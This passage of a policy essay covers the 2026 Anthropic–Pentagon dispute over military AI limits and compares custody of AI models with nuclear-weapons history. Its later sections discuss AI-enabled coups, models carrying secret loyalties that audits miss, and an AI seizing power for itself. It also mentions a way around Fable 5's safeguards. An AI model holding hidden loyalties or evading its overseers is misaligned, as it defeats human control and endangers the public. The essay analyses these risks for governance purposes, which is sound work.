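Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide service without the restrictions. The act lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business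 with the company.

### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth mainly argued that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. He accused them of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, as saying that the military could not leave its rules "in the hands of one private company". General Nichols had similarly objected in 1948 to the military sharing control of nuclear weapons, though with a public commission rather than a private company.

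The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic had ruled out. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic's limits only added a private company's right to enforce them.

Michael also made a practical case in a four-page memorandum and later sworn statements. He said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, Anthropic would have had a role like the AEC custodian's in 1955, whose approval an officer needed before inserting a capsule, except that the president could overrule the AEC.

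Michael also cited the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's role in the raid in a conversation with Palantir, the contractor whose software the military was using. Michael concluded that Anthropic might one day disable its model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic denied expressing concerns beyond routine technical discussions. The government did not dispute in court that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that he did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

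Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued on practical grounds that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This is a fair concern about any supplier, and it does not depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith.

### Anthropic's argument

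Anthropic agreed that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He gave a different reason for each of the two limits.

Amodei justified the limit on weapons by saying that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might prove vital to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. He did not present his argument as permanent, and it will weaken as models improve.

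The limit on surveillance addressed a gap in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of almost anyone's life. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal does not address Amodei's point that some of it is legal.

Amodei also accepted the department's right to choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch. He called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

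The argument from democratic command is a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms, but not to stop unrelated companies from trading with Anthropic. It also assumes that elected officials have set the rules, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress had not legislated. Until it does, "all lawful uses" largely means whatever the executive branch's lawyers consider lawful. Anthropic's position has a weakness too, because a company's rule protects the public only while the company keeps the rule and the military keeps buying from that company. The military stopped buying from Anthropic after about two years.

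### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California it challenged the designation under a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She wrote that an open dispute over contract terms has nothing to do with covert sabotage.

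Lin found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party in a memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government had also changed its argument. It first said Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It then conceded that access to a deployed model was not its true concern and argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

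The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. In April it had declined to suspend the measure, saying it would not manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

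Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the law, and concluded that the word meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of published limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning supports the idea that a company's main leverage over the military is control of the next model, since Anthropic could do nothing to the copies already delivered. But the same reasoning would apply to every company that trains its own models, which makes Henderson's warning hard to dismiss. In its request for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic said the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This slightly overstates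 his power, because the law lets him exclude a product but not take it.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. These give his prediction some support, but three cases are a small sample.

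### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also says it will not allow them to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

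The published contract language is looser than that list. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract locks in the relevant rules as they stood at signing. But the published extract gives a date for only one department policy, a January 2023 directive cited for its testing requirements.

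OpenAI soon secured stronger limits on surveillance. The first version of its terms protected only "private information", which would have left out location and browsing data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Amodei had described the gap around purchased data four days earlier. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the department had also offered Anthropic terms that included some of Anthropic's own wording (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). The two companies' written terms may have been closer than their public quarrel suggested.

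OpenAI also kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic had. It supplies them only through a cloud, where it runs and updates its own safety filters, and it has security-cleared staff working with the military. If the department mainly feared that a company could interfere with a running model, this arrangement should have worried it more than Claude Gov did.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how effective that control is. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February contract before releasing it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, in which the department asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the department say it was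 a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. Outsiders cannot check this account because the corresponding text in the February contract is also blacked out.

Google agreed in late April to classified use of its AI, on terms that gave it less say. It adjusts its safety settings at the government's request, and PYMNTS reports that it has no right to veto lawful decisions about how the government uses the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and then criticised it publicly. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

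The table shows who had the weights of the main models and who could limit their use. The last row covers Mythos, a later Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

| Model | Military use | Who had the weights | Who could limit its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | March 2025 to at least September 2026 | Anthropic had the originals; military and contractor systems had fixed copies | Anthropic, by contract only |
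| OpenAI's models | Classified use agreed in February 2026 | OpenAI had the originals; classified users reach a copy in a cloud | OpenAI, by contract and through filters it runs |
| Google's Gemini | Classified use agreed in April 2026 | Google, which runs at least some of the service on its own machines | Mainly the government, which can have the filters changed |
| Mythos | From about April 2026, by the National Security Agency | Anthropic; no separate government copy has come to light | Terms not public |

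### Changing suppliers in wartime

The US military kept using Claude after the ban. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei was later asked whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic could not see how the military used its models.

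Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September and expected to finish that month. He said the work on Maven, a targeting and command platform, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In late October, Toh and Mullins doubted that the armed forces had freed themselves from Anthropic. They also noted that the military mostly rents its AI, and that Palantir owns Maven although taxpayers paid to develop it.

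If Michael's figures are right, Anthropic's refusal disrupted the department for about seven months. The department could replace Claude because several companies had models of similar quality. The armed forces had no second supplier of atomic bombs in 1948, and a militarily decisive AI might have no close substitute either.

### The June order and the National Security Agency

In June 2026 American officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, and the company suspended them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. The order shut out even some of Mythos's inventors, possibly because American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The administration soon lifted the ban, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance.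 Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The order left the weights with Anthropic and gave the government no copy, but it showed that officials could interrupt a leading model's use without one.

The Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, kept using Mythos despite the ban on Anthropic. Senior NSA officials argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into protected foreign networks. A former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month they learned that they could ignore the instruction for now. The NSA's continued reliance on Anthropic's best model suggests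 that the government did not really fear sabotage by the company.

In August the White House told executives from the leading companies that it would review new models before release. The reviews would check whether a model could help make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Models that anyone can download and modify are exempt, and one executive complained that these can be just as dangerous. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the measures under discussion were secret and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Congress cannot easily oversee arrangements it has not seen, which was also Holifield's difficulty with the secret agreements on weapons in Europe.

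### Which public bodies could take custody?

The Defense Department has the most experience of running frontier models on classified networks. It gets them by contract, and its proven power over an unwilling company is to stop buying from it. The Defense Production Act might let the president go further, but Hegseth threatened to use it and never did, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to remove a model's safeguards. The NSA has the skills to protect model weights and an obvious use for them. Its director has always been a serving officer, so giving the agency custody of them would amount to military custody.

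On the civilian side, the Energy Department inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. The laboratories have classified computers and cleared scientists, and Amodei says Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models at the national laboratories. But the department has no general power to demand a company's model weights. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to the department for testing and hand over weights on request. The department is also less independent than the AEC was. After Trump's order in February, its nuclear weapons agency told Anthropic to stop work.

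The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangerous abilities. The department described the centre's testing agreements with companies as voluntary when it gave the centre its present name in 2025. A company can let the centre test a model without handing over the weights. Another part of Commerce administers most export controls, which are compulsory. Commerce, the civilian department with the least experience of weapons, may therefore have the strongest existing power over who can use a frontier model, though export law was not written for that purpose and gives the department no right to run the model.

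### Amodei's November proposal

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for the companies that build the most capable models. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

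David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*). The objection has some force because large companies can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones, but a law confined to the most capable models would spare most small firms.

The plan would give the government a formal say before a model is built, where it now has only an informal one. The companies would keep the weights, and the armed forces would still get access to the models by contract. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two issues in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, would need a separate law.

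## Does the nuclear record predict who would hold a decisive AI?

The nuclear record is fairly good evidence that a government would claim the final say over a militarily decisive AI, and that its leader would keep the gravest decisions. It is weaker evidence about who would hold the model's weights, because every nuclear state built its own bombs, whereas private companies build AI, mostly for civilian customers.

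### Forecasts of a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He expected AI companies to join more or less willingly, perhaps as contractors like Boeing, and did not think the state had to own them. He also expected Congress to pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Two of his reasons concern custody. He thought no company could protect the AI's weights from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should have "the nuclear button".

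Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but the early results are mixed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog, found that by May most of his technical forecasts had held up and most of his political ones had not. Defence contracts had grown, but the companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. The government had also loosened chip export controls and approved 70,000 advanced chips for two firms in the Gulf, where he had warned against building AI. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June and the White House reviews announced in August came after the scorecard and fit his forecast better, though neither gave the government its own AI project.

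The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic led other writers to reason from nuclear weapons more directly. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, started from Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have had good reason to destroy the company. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could either leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, traced the conflict to the state's need for a monopoly on force, because a government that a company could defeat could no longer make laws.

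The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar case in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. In its hypothetical, Truman has to buy his bombs in 1945 from a private company, which will supply them only with a switch that disarms them over populated areas. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* argues that critics of the Pentagon must explain who deserves this power more than the government does. The firm has a financial interest in the answer because it invests in AI and defence companies. The hypothetical also assumes that Truman has only one supplier.

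Some AI executives have sympathised with the idea of a state role. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote during the dispute that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

### Replies to the nuclear comparison

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered both Thompson and Aschenbrenner in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He compared AI to industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, without giving the state control of every factory. He added that the Pentagon could buy from several other companies, so it had little need to coerce this one. But he conceded that if only one organisation could build a decisive AI, it should not be a private company.

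Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many companies reach that level. Competition would weaken one motive for a takeover, because the armed forces could change suppliers. But Smith's worry would remain, since several companies that could each defeat the army might alarm a government more than a single one would.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, questioned whether fear of private power explained the Pentagon's behaviour. He argued that a government with that fear would act against the whole industry, guard against leaks to China and ask Congress for new laws. In March it was punishing one company over a contract. The reviews announced in August cover all the leading companies, which meets part of his test. He also accused Thompson of inferring what people should accept from what powerful states do. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson said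 he was only describing what such states do.

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in February objected to talk of a new Manhattan Project because the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through secrecy or direct control. In a paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment added that inspectors can define how much plutonium or enriched uranium is enough for a bomb. Nobody can set an equally clear threshold for computing power, because data and training methods matter too. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear treaties but a weaker one to predicting that a state would try to take control of AI.

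Most scholars who compare AI to nuclear weapons do so to draw lessons for policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. It finds that radical plans for shared control can win wide support, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. The plan failed and each nuclear state kept its own weapons, so international custody of a decisive AI is possible but has no successful nuclear precedent.

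In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked on the internet forum LessWrong whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts. He suggested that visible warning signs might prompt them to act, but worried about their record on matters such as the Iraq War. The history of nuclear custody gives some support to both views. Kennedy ordered locks after Congress warned him, but by then allied aircraft had been on alert with complete bombs for almost two years.

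### Nine states, fewer than nine cases

The table shows who has custody of nuclear weapons and who has the formal authority to order their use in all nine nuclear states. The evidence for Israel, North Korea and China is much thinner than for the others.

| State | Main custodian now | Civilian agency as custodian | Who may order use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Armed forces | AEC, 1947–67 | President |
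| Russia | Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate and the armed forces | Atomic agency, then ministry, until about 1958; soldiers did much of the work | President; a first strike formally needs the defence minister too |
| Britain | Royal Navy | None | Prime minister |
| France | Air force and navy, with gendarmes as guards | Unclear | President |
| China | Rocket Force | Unclear | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi |
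| India | Civilian scientists for most warheads; navy for perhaps 12 | Continues in part | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister |
| Pakistan | Strategic Plans Division, led by a general | None | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister |
| Israel | Probably civilian agencies | Probably continues | Prime minister and, reportedly, defence minister |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Kim Jong Un |

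The last column varies least. In every state, formal authority belongs to a political leader or a body chaired by one, though in Pakistan the army has most of the real power. Custody varies much more. At least three states have used an agency outside the armed forces, Israel probably has too, and at least two never have.

Even nine matching cases would prove little. Suppose 28 per cent of all possible nuclear states would put formal authority somewhere other than the top. Nine states chosen independently would still all put it at the top about one time in twenty. But these states did not develop independently. Soviet spies copied American designs, the Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel, and Pakistan's A. Q. Khan supplied North Korea. If those links make the nine states equivalent to only four independent cases, all four would match just as often even if 53 per cent of possible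 states put authority elsewhere.

The table therefore cannot establish a general rule about who gets custody. The reasons particular leaders had for moving weapons or keeping control of them are better evidence. If those reasons also apply to AI, six predictions follow. The predictions mainly concern the United States, where the records are fullest.

### The state would claim the final say

No nuclear state has let a private owner decide how to use a bomb. But governments never had to take one from a company, because they ran the weapons programmes themselves. The nearest precedent is the American law of 1946 under which the government took over private holdings of fissile material and compensated the owners.

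A government would probably do something similar if it thought a model could decide a war and no equal one was available elsewhere on acceptable terms. Officials already treat some models as strategic assets, as the National Security Agency's reliance on Mythos shows. But they can still choose between suppliers, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within about seven months.

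A government would not need to own AI companies to have the final say over their systems. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American government control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, then bring the companies into classified work. It would seize a company only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. In China, the article argues, the state can already steer companies through licences, procurement and access to computing power, and a seizure might drive away the researchers it needs.

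Much of the American debate is nevertheless about ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any such control. President Trump is interested in government stakes mainly for profit, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, as Patterson and Mallaby discuss in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. A stake that size would bring in money but would not by itself let officials decide how people used the company's models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation tends to begin with government stakes, subsidies and export controls.

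The prediction would be wrong if officials judged one company's model decisive, had no substitute, and still let the company overrule them on the model's military use for a year or more.

### A civilian body might hold it first

The AEC, the Soviet atomic ministry and India's scientists made the nuclear weapons they kept. They knew how to maintain the weapons, which gave them a practical claim to custody. Political leaders, at least in the United States and India, also had reasons to keep the weapons away from military officers.

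Companies make AI, so the same mechanism would leave the weights with them. A civilian agency would have to take the weights from the company and would need staff who could run and improve the model. Congress took about ten months to choose a civilian commission in 1946, and a decisive model might lose its lead in that time.

Some writers have proposed civilian arrangements. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal power to block the training of new models. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. A financial collapse would make such a transfer much easier because the owners would have less to lose, but a company with a decisive AI is unlikely to lack investors.

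This is the weakest of the six predictions. If the armed forces received a decisive model directly from its developer, as they received Claude Gov, civilian custody would never begin. Direct delivery is now the easiest route because the contracts and classified networks already exist.

### A crisis would move it towards the armed forces

Truman kept nuclear weapons in civilian custody during the Berlin blockade but began transferring them to the military around the start of the Korean War. Fear of surprise attack drove the larger transfers that followed. A crisis therefore seems to shift custody to the military when the forces can already operate the weapon and believe that asking for it would delay them.

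The armed forces can already run frontier models, though they depend on companies to improve them. The Cairo Review lists several events that might push Washington towards tighter control, including a Chinese breakthrough and military dependence on a few models. Either could lead a president to order that a copy of the weights be put on a military network, even if the developer kept the original.

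The war with Iran has not had this effect so far. The Pentagon changed suppliers during the war rather than taking over a company. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the models were replaceable and Iran did not threaten to defeat the United States. Stronger evidence would be a crisis in which the armed forces asked for a decisive system and the president left it with civilians. If that happened more than once, the Korean precedent would seem a poor guide.

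### Technical integration would end separate custody

Sealed-pit weapons left the AEC without a separate capsule to withhold, and India's missile submarines are having a similar effect. In both cases, a design that made the weapon quicker to use also made it harder to divide between two organisations.

Whether this happens with AI depends on where the model runs. A drone or submarine that may lose contact with its base needs the weights on board, so the unit would have a complete system. A large model in a data centre can stay separate from the forces that use it, and another organisation could keep the key that decrypts its weights. The armed forces would accept that only while they trusted the connection to work in a war.

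Integration would also take less from the original custodian than it did with bombs, because the developer would keep a copy of the AI to use and improve.

The prediction would be wrong if the armed forces relied on a decisive AI in combat for several years while an outside body could still switch it off. Even then, the outside body might have kept that power because of policy rather than technology. The arming plugs on National Guard missiles show that a government can have someone else hold part of a weapon when it distrusts the weapon's operators.

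### The head of government would gather use authority

Leaders have kept the right to order the use of nuclear weapons because they do not want anyone else to decide whether their country goes to nuclear war. With AI, the same reason would apply only to the most serious attacks, and a president would probably leave routine tasks to standing rules.

AI also involves deciding whether to release a model to the public, a decision with no nuclear counterpart. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Each could alone make a choice that eventually harms millions, although with AI the harm would come through what others did with the model. She points out that some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority.

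Decisions about releasing AI models have begun to move towards the White House. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and companies, agencies and presidential aides then improvised a response. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day period for officials to examine new models before release. Under this arrangement, the president can influence releases but has no clear legal authority to decide them.

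A law requiring a second official's consent for the gravest uses of AI would count against the prediction if presidents obeyed it. So would commanders repeatedly starting major AI attacks without orders or standing permission from above.

### Locks would come late, after outside inspection

Kennedy did not order locks on nuclear weapons until 1962, after members of Congress had inspected the weapons in Europe. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

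The resistance would probably recur with AI, but inspection would be harder. Holifield could see a bomb under an aircraft and count the guards, but an AI inspector would need access to classified computers to learn who could run a model. Officials may show Congress very little.

Companies also have a commercial reason to lock their weights early with encryption, which protects against theft. The prediction therefore applies mainly to locks that restrain authorised users, such as a key held by a civilian office. If the government required such a lock before it first deployed a decisive system, and no outside investigation had prompted it, AI would not have followed the nuclear sequence. The evidence for that sequence comes almost entirely from one country.

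### Space, codes and cyber war

Three other technologies resemble AI more closely in some respects, and they do not all support these predictions.

Space is the best precedent for dividing a technology by purpose. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress put civilian space work under a new agency, NASA, and left weapons and military operations to the Department of Defense. The first American astronauts flew on modified military missiles. In 1960 the Army's leading rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, moved to NASA, so an alarming Soviet advance had helped to shift people and equipment from the armed forces to civilians. The armed forces could accept this loss because they kept their own missiles. An AI model is even easier to copy than a rocket, so civilians could plausibly hold a general version and the military a special one, though NASA's custody of its rockets did nothing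 to restrain the military ones.

Cryptography is the clearest counterexample to the expectation that states will keep control. Until the 1970s the NSA dominated advanced American work on codes. Academic researchers then published methods that anyone could use, and businesses needed them to protect their data. The government restricted exports of strong encryption and in 1993 proposed a chip that would let officials recover the keys, but few people wanted it. By 2000 the government had relaxed most export rules. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from 2025, says that attempts at control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed for cryptography.

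Encryption runs on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading model takes a data centre that officials can find. This favours the state at first, but it would matter less once others could match the model, which Patel expects to take about a year for today's best systems. The state might then have a monopoly on decisive AI for only a short time. Even after it lost its monopoly on cryptography, however, the NSA remained one of the world's strongest codebreakers.

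Cyber warfare may be the closest match, because the weapon is software and the same access to a network can serve spying or attack. The Pentagon placed its new Cyber Command beside the NSA and in 2010 put one officer in charge of both. Congress later restricted attempts to separate the two jobs. This supports the prediction about technical integration, since shared tools and staff made separate control harder. Cyber warfare fits the prediction about use authority less well. In 2018 President Trump gave the Secretary of Defense more freedom to approve cyber operations without a long White House review, because the old process was too slow for frequent use.

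The NSA already uses Mythos. If the first decisive AI is a better system of the same kind, it may enter military custody as a routine upgrade, without any president having to make the choice Truman faced in 1948.

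## Would civilian custody keep a decisive AI from being turned on the public?

Civilian custody alone probably would not prevent this. The American custody dispute was about war abroad, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for ruling a country. In August 1991 Gorbachev's captors could probably have launched Soviet missiles, but they needed soldiers to take Moscow, and the coup collapsed after elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building. An AI that could replace soldiers, police and officials would have let them proceed without those units, and a civilian leader could misuse such an AI as easily as a general could.

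### The people a ruler needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025). Even dictators have needed many people to fight, make arrests and run the government, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government, both of which automation weakens. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government harms them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

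An order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that a president who has lost an election needs twenty commanders to keep him in office, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is about 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number he needs to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to about 51 per cent. These calculations assume that each commander decides independently, but real commanders watch one another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research on past coups to show that visible signs of who is in control affect whether units comply.

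Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to remove the need for cooperation in three ways:

- A head of government or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- The people who build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it would act on only after the armed forces had deployed it.
- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

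*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that foreign enemies could also take control of an automated army through a cyber-attack. Testing offers limited protection against secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors seldom detected a secret loyalty when they could only question the model.

The argument depends on AI being able to do these jobs. In 2026 it can do a lot of office work and hacking, but governments still need people to make arrests and hold streets. A leader could therefore automate much of the bureaucracy before he could automate the army. He might use AI to search purchased data for opponents, or to watch officials for signs of disloyalty, while his soldiers could still refuse to fire. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers gradual concentration of power probably more plausible than a coup. Officials would still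 sign decisions, but AI systems would determine which options they had.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an AI might take power for itself instead of for a plotter, who would have to trust it and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but the public would be no safer if a careless one went ahead.

### Proposed safeguards

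Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside bodies. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. None of these measures depends on whether the main holder of the AI is a soldier or a civilian.

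Using several suppliers resembles an old defence against coups, in which rulers divide armed force among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that the AI version works only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a civilian office, a cloud firm and a second military command could each stop a misused system. If they answered to different people, plotters would need allies in all three. But if the president could dismiss the head of the office, replace the commander and cancel the firm's contracts, he might be able to keep all three from acting.

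Rules that make models refuse illegal orders would meet political resistance too. At a House roundtable in April, Representative John McGuire worried that a model's "moral" conclusions might stop American forces from taking lethal action, according to Newsday.

### Four possible custodians

The table compares four possible custodians, assuming that each has the best model to itself.

| Custodian | Could it seize power? | Could the head of government use the AI against rivals? | Could anyone else see and stop misuse? |
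|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Most easily, since they already have weapons and bases | Yes, unless officers refuse | Congress and military lawyers, as far as secrecy allows |
| Civilian agency under the president | With difficulty, unless the AI can replace troops | Most easily, since he can dismiss its head | Congress, if the agency tells it; courts, usually afterwards |
| Independent commission | With difficulty, since several members would have to agree | With difficulty, if he cannot dismiss the members or order a transfer | Dissenting members, and Congress if they can report to it |
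| Private company | Possibly, through secret loyalties or a government's dependence on it | Only with its help or by coercing it | Few outsiders, unless the law gives them access |

A civilian agency would be less able than the armed forces to seize power for itself, but it could be more dangerous in a president's hands. American law generally bars the Army from policing the public, while civilian agencies investigate, arrest, tax and deport people every day. Moving an AI from the Pentagon to one of these agencies could make it easier to use against the public. Lavrenty Beria, the former security police chief in charge of the Soviet bomb, could have done little against Soviet citizens with the bomb but much more with a decisive AI.

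The AEC was an independent commission, the arrangement that looks best on paper, yet the president could still order it to hand over its bombs. A commission for AI would need a law that let it refuse such orders, at least when the government wanted to use the system at home. Its members might also be easier to dismiss than the AEC's were. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions with similar legal protection while lawsuits over their dismissals continued. And if the commission could refuse everyone, a majority of its members would have great power without having been elected.

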